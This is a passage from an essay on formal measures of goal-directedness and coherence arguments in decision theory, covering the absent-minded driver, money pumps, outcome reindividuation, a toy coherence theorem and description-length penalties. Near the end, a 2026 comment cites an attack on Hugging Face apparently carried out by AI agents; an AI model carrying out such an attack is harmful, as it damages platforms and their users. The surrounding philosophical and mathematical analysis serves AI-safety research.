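The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced. In the version McGregor and colleagues use, a motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to leave at the second. The driver has no memory and so can't tell whether any exits have gone by. The driver can choose only the probability p of continuing at each exit.

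To succeed, the driver must continue once and then turn off, which has probability p(1 − p). Always continuing and always turning off both succeed with probability 0. The maximum is 1/4, reached only at p = 1/2, so tossing a fair coin at every exit is uniquely optimal among memoryless policies.

The four-step argument fails here at step 2, which requires splitting the coin-tossing policy into one policy that continues at the first exit and another that turns off there, with both tossing coins afterward. A driver needs some memory to treat the first exit differently from the second. The memoryless alternatives are to always continue or always turn off, and choosing between them with a single coin toss before the trip gives a success rate of 0.

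In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein responded to a debate about whether the example is paradoxical. Once the driver has passed the first exit, turning off for certain would be best, yet the plan is still to toss a coin. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argued that the considerations at the two stages differ but are consistent. Whether or not the example is paradoxical, p = 1/2 is the only best plan.

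The exception is narrow, because the original theorem still holds within any limited class that includes every deterministic policy. The limits must also come from facts about the agent. Otherwise, an observer could choose a class containing only one policy, which would be uniquely optimal because there would be no alternatives.

### A graded measure

The theorem gives a yes-or-no answer, but a robot that goes left 90% of the time seems closer to having a goal than one that tosses a fair coin. The goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues captures this difference. As in the lottery, it compares the best-fitting model of an agent with a given goal to uniform guessing. The candidate models are the most random policies that reach each attainable level of expected utility, and they represent agents that pursue the goal with different degrees of skill. In symbols, the score is the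 maximum, over these policies π′, of the average of

Σ [log₂ π′(action | past) + log₂(number of available actions)]

where the sum runs over the system's decisions and the average is over its actual behavior. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese, with two directions to choose from, scores 1 bit. A mouse that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits. One that always runs away also scores 1 bit, because "avoids cheese" predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

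The three-move robot from the previous section, with its random sounds, shows how the measure treats fitted functions:

| Policy | Utility function | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always twitch | 1 whenever the robot twitches three times | 3 bits |
| Always twitch | 1 only for three twitches and two silences | 1.75 bits |
| Always twitch | Depends only on the sounds | 0 bits |
| Always twitch | Constant | 0 bits |
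| Fair coin at every move | Any function | 0 bits |

The top row is Dewey's function, and 3 bits is the highest possible score for three two-way choices. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a uniquely optimal policy always gets the highest possible score. The function for the exact history scores less because no action can bring any utility after the first noise, so the function is useless as a predictor from then on.

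If the robot cannot affect the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is uniform guessing, so the score is zero and the zero-reward explanation gets no credit. The coin tosser also scores zero for every goal if the observer knows the probabilities, as in the lottery, and not just one recorded run.

### Restricting the utility functions

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a stated class of utility functions. If the class includes all functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They accept this and say it is why measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own output text would reveal little. To avoid the problem, they define the utility functions over other variables, such as the states the actions lead to.

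How well this works depends on how much the other variables reveal about the actions. Suppose a robot on a line always moves left, right, left. Three of the eight possible sequences, including this one, end one step left of the start. If utility can depend only on the final position, the best prediction gives each of the three a probability of 1/3, and the score is log₂(8/3), or 1.4 bits. If utility can depend on the position after every move, the positions reveal all the actions and the score rises to 3 bits. A robot whose steering has jammed to the left scores 3 bits in both cases, because only one sequence ends three steps to the left.

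An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows a milder form of the same fitting. They trained policies in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal area while wind pushes it toward a cliff, and varied the goal area from one square to four. With four squares, the optimal policy scored 18.9 for the reward function it was optimal for (in natural logarithms, so each unit is about 1.44 bits). When they used a neural network to search for a better-fitting function of the states, the score rose to 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares, a narrower goal than the actual one, predicted its behavior better.

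The search was much less successful when the policy acted at random more often. The best function it found scored 26.1 when the policy acted at random 10% of the time and 0.09 when it did so 90% of the time.

The restriction therefore removes the automatic maximum, but the score still depends on choosing the variables well. If the system pursues something the variables don't include, the score may be misleadingly low. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

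### Stones, black holes and missing cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the measure depends too much on how someone models the situation. Besides the cheese-craving stone, they describe a mouse in a maze with no cheese, and another in a maze where a black hole has replaced the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. In all three cases random behavior is indistinguishable from optimal behavior, so a careless definition would count anything as goal-directed toward whatever it can't influence.

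MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero to a mouse in a maze without cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that no behavior could score higher there, so the zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is correct, but a zero means only that the mouse's behavior gives no evidence of the goal, and even a mouse that badly wants cheese gives none in a maze without any.

They are less sure about the black hole, because it is unclear whether the mouse's moves "affect" the utility. But if both directions lead to equal utility, all policies have the same expected utility, so the score is zero whether or not the moves count as affecting the utility.

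The stone is a harder case than they suggest. If the model gives it only one action, staying put, it scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits. But if the modeler lists three actions (stay, left and right) and lets utility depend on the stone's position, a function that rewards its present position scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, because the stone always "chooses" to stay. The measure can't detect from the stone's behavior that two of the actions were never available.

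Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it. A mouse that always reaches the only piece of cheese in a maze scores the same for "get cheese" as for "get this piece of cheese". Replacing the piece with another might distinguish these two goals, but many other specific versions would remain. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

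### Whether agency depends on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues more broadly that whether a system counts as an agent depends on arbitrary choices by the observer. An agent is commonly said to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior to pursue that goal. The paper argues that each condition depends on one such choice, and calls the four choices together a "reference frame". For example, a stuck thermostat might have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof to later work.

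The coin tosser supports the claim about boundaries, because whether it has a testing environment depends on where we draw the boundary of the robot. If the coin is inside the robot, the policy is random and no environment makes it uniquely optimal. If the coin is outside and the robot only sees how it lands, the policy becomes "left on heads, right on tails". That policy is deterministic, so there is a testing environment in which it is uniquely optimal. The paper gives the example of a learning program whose random-number generator can fall on either side of the boundary.

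But once we fix the boundary, the same robot is a counterexample to the paper's claim that "every input-output system can be well-explained in terms of goal-directedness". A robot that chooses by coin toss is optimal only for goals that rank left and right equally, and these goals predict its choices no better than guessing. The paper cites the zero reward function as support, but that function is consistent with all behavior, so it doesn't explain any particular behavior. The observer picks which goal to test, but how much any goal could help predict a system's choices depends on the system.

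Deterministic systems need a different reply, since some goal always fits them perfectly. I think the best one is that although an observer has to choose which goal to attribute to a system, some choices are better than others, and experiments can show which. Suppose a working thermostat and a stuck one both have their heaters set to 20, and both rooms are at 20 degrees. Someone then rewires the heaters so that a setting of 20 heats the room to 25. The working thermostat lowers its setting, and the stuck one doesn't. The goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" correctly predicts what the working thermostat does but not what the stuck one does, whatever goal the observer preferred beforehand.

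MacDermott and colleagues discuss a test of this kind by Kenton and coauthors, who define an agent as a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change. The test rules out goals about the room, but it doesn't eliminate the frame. Its result can change when someone describes the same situation with different variables, and the goal "always output 20" still fits the stuck thermostat after the rewiring.

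Another reply is that the frame-dependence argument considers only inputs and outputs. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that outside descriptions of agency can vary with the level of agency the observer assumes, and it looks for a definition within the system itself. The rigged drum and the jammed drum in the lottery behaved identically but had different causes, so there can be a fact about a system's goal that its behavior alone does not establish. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse engineering a neural network might reveal which variables it is directed toward, but they consider the methods immature.

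These replies leave the observer with fewer free choices than the paper claims, but the observer still chooses which variables a goal may refer to. A stone can score 1.6 bits if its goal may refer to its own position, but it scores zero if its goal may refer only to things it can't affect.

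## A trader going in circles: which differences between outcomes may count

A trader starts with an apple and pays a dealer one cent to swap it for a banana, another cent to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third cent to swap the cherry for an apple. The trader now has an apple again and three cents less. Decision theorists call such a loop a *money pump* and use it to argue that the trader's preferences are irrational. But whether a utility function fits these choices depends on which differences between outcomes are allowed to affect utility, just as the stone's score depended on whether its goal could refer to its own position.

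Suppose that utility may depend only on the fruit, and that each payment shows a strict preference for the new fruit. Then

u(banana) > u(apple), u(cherry) > u(banana) and u(apple) > u(cherry).

Together these give u(apple) > u(apple), which is impossible, so no utility function over fruit alone fits. If the swaps were free, a constant utility function would fit, because swapping and keeping would tie. A payment rules out indifference only if the trader would rather keep the cent.

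An indicator function over the whole history can fit the trader's behavior. Suppose the dealer makes three offers, each offering the next fruit in the cycle for one cent, and the trader accepts or refuses each, giving eight possible histories. A function that assigns one to "accept, accept, accept" and zero to the other seven makes the loop uniquely optimal, with a score of 3 bits if all eight are equally likely under the baseline.

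A much more ordinary utility function also fits the trader's choices. Someone might want a banana at breakfast, a cherry at lunch and an apple at dinner, and pay a cent for each. Grace gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler wanted the trip, so the airline hasn't money-pumped them, even though they are back where they started with less money.

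### What the trader has at the end

Letting utility depend only on the fruit and money the trader has after the last offer doesn't exclude the loop. Losing three cents may itself be the aim. A function that assigns one to "an apple and three cents less" and zero to everything else still makes the loop uniquely optimal, because the money left shows how many swaps took place and no other history ends with those holdings.

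To rule out the loop as optimal, we have to assume that more money is better when the fruit is the same. Refusing every offer is then better than the loop, because it leaves the trader with the same apple and three more cents. The table shows the highest score the loop can get under any permitted ordering.

| What utility may depend on | Highest score for the loop | Is the loop optimal under that ordering? |
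| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole history | 3 bits | Yes, uniquely |
| Final fruit and money | 3 bits | Yes, uniquely |
| Final fruit and money, with more money better | 2 bits | No, refusing every offer is better |
| Final fruit only | 2 bits | Yes, but it ties with refusing every offer |

The assumption about money matters more as the trading continues. A trader who accepts all of thirty offers goes around ten times. An indicator function for that history gives it 30 bits. If more money is better, no ordering of the final holdings can give that history more than about 1.6 bits, because about a third of all histories end with an apple, and all the others in that third lose less money.

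The usual presentations of the argument don't emphasize this assumption. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes Steve Omohundro's version, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxi rides. The money is wasted only if the passenger doesn't want the rides for their own sake. In the general form of a coherence theorem that Arbital then describes, if no consistent preference ordering fits an agent's behavior, the agent must be following a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Applying this definition requires a standard of "better", which for the fruit trader is money.

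*There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems people cite as coherence theorems establishes that an agent who violates its conditions will follow a dominated strategy. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, for instance, only gives the conditions under which we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility. In the fruit trader's case, the inequalities show that no ranking of fruit fits the trades, but we need a separate premise about money to conclude that the trader loses by them.

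### When the menu is part of the outcome

Circular choices can also be reasonable when nobody is trading. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But between a big and a small apple, you take the small one. Your choices form a circle, but they make sense because you took the small apple to be polite.

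In another of Sen's examples, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. The extra apple changes the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which violates standard conditions for consistent choice. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused", because we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

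The obvious fix is to include the alternatives in the description of the outcome. "A big apple, with an orange left for the friend" and "a big apple, with a small one left for the friend" then become different outcomes. The guest ranks the first highest and the second lowest, so the guest's preferences no longer form a circle. Philosophers call this *fine individuation* or *reindividuation*.

It works just as well for the fruit trader. We only have to split the apple in two:

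| Outcome | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| An apple, when the alternative is a cherry | 3 |
| A cherry | 2 |
| A banana | 1 |
| An apple, when the alternative is a banana | 0 |

Every swap now moves the trader up this list by one place. We can do the same for any choices if we treat every option on every menu as a separate outcome, then assign a utility of one to whatever the agent chooses from each menu and zero to whatever it leaves. This is an indicator function again, with menus in place of histories.

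In *Rational preference*, the philosopher James Dreier (1996) saw that this freedom threatens to make the axioms of decision theory trivial, a serious problem for him because he hoped to defend the theory as an account of practical rationality. Suppose someone chooses X over Y one day, Y over Z the next, and Z over X on the third. The Y of the first day is not exactly the Y of the second, since at least the date has changed. Dreier concluded that nobody could ever reveal intransitive preferences through behavior alone. Shah later recommended Dreier's paper as a more thorough version of the essay about the twitching robot.

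### Broome's rule

The philosopher John Broome had raised the same problem with a character called Maurice, as *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) explains. Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. If "home, having turned down the mountains" counts as a separate outcome, his preferences are transitive.

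Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, who wants only the highest return on an investment. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he dislikes certain pairings. Splitting "Fiat" into two outcomes makes Herb's preferences transitive too, and if even his preferences can be made transitive this way, requiring transitivity can hardly constrain anyone.

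Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In an equivalent version, we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational agent must be indifferent between any two that don't differ in this way. If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, Maurice can split "home" into two outcomes. Herb can't split "Fiat", because the other share on offer doesn't affect the return.

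This rule removes most indicator functions for exact histories. Nothing makes it rational to prefer one path of a stray photon to another, so histories that differ only in the photon's path must have equal value. The function then has to assign the value 1 to a large group of histories, which lowers the score, as other kinds of coarse-graining do.

The rule still allows the fruit trader to have the goal of losing three cents. It is rational to have a preference between two final holdings that differ by three cents, so they remain separate outcomes, and the rule doesn't specify which one the trader must prefer. To exclude the loop, we would have to add that it is irrational to want less money.

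Broome's rule requires us to judge which preferences are rational before we can test whether they are consistent. Many decision theorists want to avoid such judgments. They follow a view, going back to David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and only combinations of preferences can be. Broome argued that this view fails because, without such judgments, the demand for consistency rules nothing out.

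The judgments are also hard to make. In Filipović's version of the story, Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly if he had just turned down a trip to them. To decide whether feeling silly makes "home" a different outcome, we have to know whether the feeling changes how good it is to stay home. But Filipović argues that we can't settle this without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally treat the two outcomes as different.

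### Asking the agent

Dreier looked for a test that wouldn't prescribe what people may want. The finer description of Maurice's preferences commits him to some comparisons that nobody could offer him as choices. He has to prefer "home, when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering, for example, although anyone who chooses between home and the mountains has the mountains as an alternative. Dreier thought that Maurice could still imagine staying home without any cowardice and say whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. His preferences are transitive if he would, and irrational if he wouldn't or if he never cared about the difference.

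For the fruit trader, this means asking whether an apple whose alternative is a cherry would be better than a banana. A machine that follows three fixed rules for swapping fruit has no preference between the two, so an observer can't excuse its behavior by inventing one. But an agent that sincerely cares about the exact history of its trades would pass Dreier's test. The test therefore excludes indicator functions that exist only in the observer's mind, but using it means we can no longer judge consistency from behavior.

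Mamou and Filipović both consider the test inadequate. Mamou imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves Rome, but going there when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer "home, when the alternative is Rome" to the mountains. Dreier could test other comparisons too, but then agents would have to examine a great many imaginary choices. Filipović objects that Herb can easily have the required imaginary preferences, and they don't make his circle of investments any more sensible.

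Grace also uses what happens inside the agent, but to predict how its behavior will change. In one example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, for evening access only. Suppose the program chooses based on preferences for a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs them inconsistently. Grace argues that it then has a reason to change, even though an observer could fit its record with a utility function that favors exactly this sequence of deals.

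Mamou's own answer is that decision theory has always assumed a description that contains everything relevant to the agent. If so, there is nothing to redescribe afterward, and whether the description is acceptable is a question for a separate theory. That assumption would also exclude distinctions an observer invents. Filipović replies that Herb cares which share is offered next to Fiat, so a description that includes everything relevant to Herb makes his preferences transitive. To use this approach on an unfamiliar system, we would also need to know what it cares about, which is usually what we fitted a utility function to find out.

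### Keeping the outcomes coarse

Filipović prefers not to split outcomes at all. Outcomes are then things a person can choose or exchange whatever the alternatives were, such as a trip to Rome or $100. This excludes "an apple, when the alternative is a cherry" and any exact history of trades that includes every refused offer, so the indicator functions that cause trouble are no longer available.

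The drawback is that Maurice's reasonable preferences are now intransitive, so no utility function represents them. Filipović accepts this and concludes that only some kinds of decisions require transitivity. Maurice could instead use a rule such as taking the first acceptable option, and he would then never go in circles.

Money pumps can't settle how finely to describe outcomes, because they work only on coarsely described ones. Maurice's preferences are transitive under the fine description, yet he would pay to exchange the mountains for Rome, pay again to exchange Rome for home, and pay a third time to exchange home for the mountains, because refusing them would be cowardly. Broome thought this trick unfair, like stealing someone's shirt and selling it back, because the new offer turns staying home into refusing the mountains. Filipović answers that the dealer knows nothing Maurice doesn't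 know, and that an argument about practical losses should apply to this kind of trade. Such losses may be rare. Filipović cites a 2016 review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, which covered more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms and found no evidence that anyone had money-pumped them.

Limiting utility to final outcomes creates a different problem, because people often have good reasons to care how an outcome came about. A mother with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child directly, though one child gets the treat either way. *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* considers whether expected utility theory can accommodate her preference by redescribing the outcomes, and whether doing so would leave the theory without content.

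### A theorem about end states

If we limit utility to end states, we can prove that some behavior has no good explanation. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) proves this for a world that is in some state at each of a fixed number of steps. The agent's action can depend on the current state and the time, and the state and action together determine the next state. Only the state at the final time T has value.

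If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in this trivial case. One of them is "always stay in the current state", in a world where the agent could move from any state to any other at every step:

1. Suppose the agent starts in state A. It could have ended anywhere but ends in A, so if its policy is optimal, no final state is better than A.
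2. The same reasoning applies if it starts in B, C or any other state.
3. Every state is therefore at least as good as every other, so all of them have the same value.

For example, an indicator function for the place where a rock lies fits the rock's actual behavior. But if the rock would have stayed wherever anyone put it, and we pretend that it could have moved, the only ranking of places that explains its whole policy is one in which they all tie.

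The general proof works backward from the end. The value of a state one step before T is the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it, and so on back to the start. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value available. Suppose the agent moves from one state to X when it could have moved to Y, and from another state to Y when it could have moved to X. Then X and Y must be equally valuable, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, only a constant utility function makes the policy optimal. Otherwise, we can group the states that must have equal value and rank the groups by the agent's choices between them, which gives a nonconstant utility function that makes the policy optimal.

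*Coherence of Caches and Agents* introduces a similar idea with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. If the program stores its results, we can use this rule to check them against each other. The values of successive states must likewise be consistent with each other.

The theorem also rules out the fruit trader if the state is just the fruit. With two offers left, the trader can end with any of the three fruits, whichever one they start with. A trader who always swaps goes from an apple to a cherry, from a banana to an apple, or from a cherry to a banana. For this to be optimal, each fruit must be a best final fruit, so all three have the same value.

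If the state includes money, "always swap" is optimal for an agent that wants to lose as many cents as possible. If the state includes a complete diary, the theorem rules out nothing, because the final state then records the whole history, and two agents with different diaries can never reach the same state. In a discussion of the essay on the twitching robot, Shah therefore doubted that switching from histories to states of the world would be enough, unless the states were very coarse and included only features that humans care about.

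Wentworth and Lorell expect that, more generally, coherence constrains behavior when an agent acts now to influence something later. They compare this to electric fields, where the right arrangement of charges can produce any field, but the field in empty space has to obey strict equations. Similarly, rewards at every step can make any policy optimal, while a goal at a distant time limits what an optimal policy can do before then. The result also holds approximately for agents that are only approximately optimal, since their inconsistent choices between two states show that the states' values are close rather than equal.

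The proof fails completely if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. A commenter under *A simple toy coherence theorem* also objected that the theorem assumes an agent that assigns utilities to outcomes. The commenter found it plausible that such agents would be dangerous, but asked for an argument that a superintelligent AI system would be one.

### Choices that share outcomes

The theorem is nontrivial because different starting points lead to the same final states. A common reply to the claim that any behavior fits some utility function uses the same idea. A utility function describes what an agent would do in every possible choice, and these choices have outcomes in common, but one history contains only a few of the choices.

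Wei Dai described a program that chooses A when offered A and B. After a reset, it is offered B and C and chooses B. After another reset, it is offered C and A and chooses C. No utility function over A, B and C reproduces all three choices, although any two of them are consistent with one.

This constraint becomes severe with more options. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to choose one option from each pair. Only 10! = 3,628,800 of these agree with some ranking without ties. An agent that chose at random would therefore have about one chance in 9.7 million of looking consistent.

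But this argument also needs a rule about which outcomes are the same. One response to Dai's program was to treat the three menus as having six different outcomes, two on each. The program then prefers the first to the second, the third to the fourth, and the fifth to the sixth. No outcome appears in more than one comparison, so the preferences can't contradict each other. The respondent expected there to be a standard way to choose descriptions that keeps them useful for prediction.

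In a debate about the twitching robot, a critic argued that appealing to preferences over histories works less well once we specify everything a system would do in other circumstances. Shah agreed that expected utility maximization isn't vacuous in that case. I think this concedes too much. Dewey's function already covers everything an agent would do, and it fits every deterministic policy, because two different pasts never lead to the same complete history. Knowing the agent's other choices constrains the utility function only if some of those choices share outcomes.

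### Preferences that training would remove

In a 2026 comment under Shah's essay, Yudkowsky argued that training would remove arbitrary preferences over histories. He wrote that the fruit trader's loss of three cents was only the theory, and that in practice both training and evolution select against going in circles. His example was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argued that AI agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

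Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this adds the premise that the agent cares about outcomes, which the coherence argument lacked. Byrnes accepts the premise and expects powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thinks the debate should focus on whether and how that will happen.

Byrnes imagined a pretend stock market in a high school to show how much depends on the premise. If the students don't care about ending with the most play money and would rather make prices show their favorite silly numbers, they will leave obvious chances for profit untaken. Another participant answered that those students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who trade consistently. This reply supports Yudkowsky's side where such competition exists, but it depends on someone in the class wanting the money.

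They also disagreed about what the term "coherence arguments" covers. One participant held that it has always covered a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's point about training. Byrnes thought it normally covers only the argument that a system that steers effectively toward outcomes has consistent preferences, not the forecast that developers will keep training systems to steer that way.

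## Simple and random sequences: charging for the description of the target

Broome's rule and the theorem about end states both limit which utility functions an observer may use. A more direct repair allows any utility function but subtracts from the score the number of bits needed to state the target. A random-looking run of thirty coin flips takes about 30 bits to write down, which cancels the 30 bits it gets under its own indicator function. "All heads" takes fewer bits, so a run of thirty heads can keep some of its score.

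In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky replies to the coin problem that we can suppose a mind only if doing so shortens the total description. This idea comes from Minimum Message Length, a form of Occam's razor. A sender states a hypothesis and then uses it to encode the data, and the best hypothesis is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

### Moving bits from the data to the hypothesis

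A sender can report thirty fair coin flips by writing "fair coin" and then the results, which take one bit each. If the sender instead writes "a mind wanted the following string" and then the string, no separate data is needed. But this only moves the 30 bits from the data to the hypothesis, and the words about the mind make the message longer.

Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* considers six coin flips that come up HTTHHT. The hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to produce exactly this sequence fits 64 times better than a fair coin, but it takes six bits to specify the sequence. Each of those bits must reduce the hypothesis's plausibility by at least a factor of two. Otherwise, we would eventually conclude that all fair coins are fixed. Similarly, someone who explains the sequence 0101010101 by saying "a witch did it" still has to describe what "it" was.

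A reader objected that a witch seems more likely to produce 01010101 than 00011011, so blaming the witch might save a few bits. The reply was that the saving would come from a short program for the pattern, which the sender could transmit without mentioning the witch.

In Bayesian terms, suppose a mind that controls the coin always gets the string it wants, and let w be the prior probability that such a mind would want the string that came up. Then

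odds of a mind after the flips = odds before × 2³⁰ × w

If w is the same for every string, it cancels the factor of 2³⁰, as in the comparison with p-values. But w can vary. If we think one such mind in 1,024 would want all heads, then seeing thirty heads multiplies the odds of a mind by 2²⁰, or about a million. The remaining probability is spread over the other strings, so on average each is very slight evidence against a mind.

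In *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that we need an uneven prior like this to recognize a mind at all. If aliens kept making cheesecakes in many places, we would readily conclude that they liked cheesecake. Someone who expected no order in a mind's goals would think the dust on a desk was as likely to be a mind's work as anything else.

Repetition can also make up for the bits needed to describe an arbitrary target. Suppose the same random-looking string of thirty flips comes up thirty times in a row. Describing the string once takes 30 bits, and "repeat" takes a few more, but together they describe all 900 flips, so the message is almost 870 bits shorter than listing every flip. Yudkowsky compares this to a business in which the evidence used to infer the target and the mind's power is an expense, and only the remaining evidence is profit.

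### A bound for targets chosen afterward

A general charge needs a standard way to measure descriptions. The description length K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in a fixed programming language. The language must be *self-delimiting*, which means that no complete program is the beginning of another, so the computer can tell where each program ends. The score after the charge is

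net score = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, call this the *randomness deficiency* of x. Under the baseline P, the chance that the net score is k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ:

1. Assign to each program the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. A program of n bits gets an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ.
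2. No program is the beginning of another, so the intervals don't overlap, and their lengths add up to at most 1. The sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all x is therefore at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, and *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the same proof.
3. If x has a net score of at least k, then P(x) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ × 2^(−K(x)).
4. Adding this up over every such x gives a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ × 1.

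The same limit holds without any correction for description length if the target is fixed in advance. Here the observer may choose the target after seeing the outcome, as long as the number of bits assigned to each possible target is fixed in advance. The earlier correction for preparing N orderings is the special case that assigns log₂ N bits to every ordering.

The proof also works for larger targets. Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, imagines a thousand coin flips that look random until someone notices that every third flip alternates between heads and tails. A fair coin does this with probability 2⁻³³², and the pattern takes only a few words to state, so subtracting the length of its description leaves most of the 332 bits. Nobody named the pattern beforehand, but the combined probability of all simple, very improbable patterns is still small.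 Shen adds that we can regard this collection of patterns as specified in advance, for example in his paper.

For a general utility function u, we subtract K(u) from Yudkowsky's score. The chance of scoring at least k + K(u) bits with a given u is at most 2⁻ᵏ × 2^(−K(u)), and summed over all u, these chances again come to at most 2⁻ᵏ. *Problems of robustness for universal coding schemes* (2008) gives a version for infinite sequences that uses a slightly different description length. Even if an observer watches the flips one by one and stops when the net score looks best, the chance that the net score ever reaches k bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

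Subtracting the description length K(x) also fixes the problem with Bayesian updating. Two to the power of the net score equals 2^(−K(x)) ÷ P(x), which is how many times more probable x would be if it came from a mind that wants each x with probability 2^(−K(x)) and always gets what it wants than if it came from chance. The net score therefore measures how far the outcome should raise the odds of that mind against chance. Testing for a mind with different preferences would require subtracting different amounts.

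### A thousand heads and a thousand random flips

A record of a thousand heads and a record of a thousand random flips each score 1,000 bits under their own indicator functions. A program that prints "heads" a thousand times might be 50 bits long, and subtracting that length leaves a net score of 950 bits. The random flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than themselves. By the bound, the chance that their net score is 20 bits or more is less than one in a million.

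The average net score under the baseline is at most zero, because no self-delimiting code has an average length below the entropy. If the length of the target's description is not subtracted, an observer who refits the target after every run has an average score equal to the entropy.

Shen describes a practical version of the problem, in which a factory sells shuffled decks to a casino and wants its inspectors to reject badly shuffled ones. A good shuffle makes all 52! orders equally likely, so each has a fitted score of about 225.6 bits. An inspector who subtracts an order's description length from this score can reject a deck sorted by suit and rank and still pass nearly all shuffled decks.

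The inspector can't calculate K, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. A compression program gives only an upper limit on K, and so a lower limit on the net score. Shen discusses pseudorandom generators, which turn a short "seed" of perhaps 1,000 bits into ten billion bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. Their existence depends on an unproved but widely believed assumption. The output has a true net score of nearly ten billion bits, but an observer without the seed would calculate about zero.

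### "Whatever actually happens"

Fernandez's description of the twitching robot's utility function seems to avoid the penalty for describing the target at length. "One for whatever actually happens, zero for everything else" is equally short for every history.

A program for a utility function takes a history as input and returns its value, but nothing in the input shows whether that history actually happened. A program that treats every input as the actual history returns 1 for all of them, so it computes the constant utility function, which scores 0 bits. To return 1 only for h\*, the program has to contain enough information to identify h\*. We could recover h\* by running the program on every possible history until it returns 1, so K(h\*) can exceed K(u) by at most a constant.

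Fernandez makes the same point less formally in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, writing that the phrase "hides all of the complexity". The phrase identifies a target only for someone who already knows the history and so no longer needs a description of it.

### Choosing the language

Description length depends on the programming language, and an observer can exploit this. Let h\* be a record of a thousand random coin flips. Put a 1 in front of every program in an ordinary language, and let the new program "0" output h\*. The new language is still self-delimiting. It describes h\* in one bit and needs only one bit more than the old language for anything else, so the net score of h\* rises from about zero to 999.

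This doesn't contradict the bound, because someone who had chosen this language before the flips would have had almost no chance of seeing h\*. By Kraft's inequality, no language can describe more than 1,024 strings in ten bits or less, so at most about one in a million sequences of thirty flips can have a net score of 20 bits or more in any one language. The observer has to choose the language after seeing the history, as with the utility function in the original construction.

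The usual defense is that the choice of language changes description lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Fernandez uses this to argue that people who use different languages will disagree by at most a constant about how goal-directed a system is. A 300-bit difference between two ordinary languages hardly matters for a million flips, but it could decide the result for thirty. Shen accepts that, strictly speaking, this uncertainty prevents us from calling one event simpler than another.

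We could also count the length of a translator for the language. A translator for the rigged language has to contain h\*, so it adds about 1,000 bits and the advantage disappears. But the translator's length also depends on the language we write it in, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

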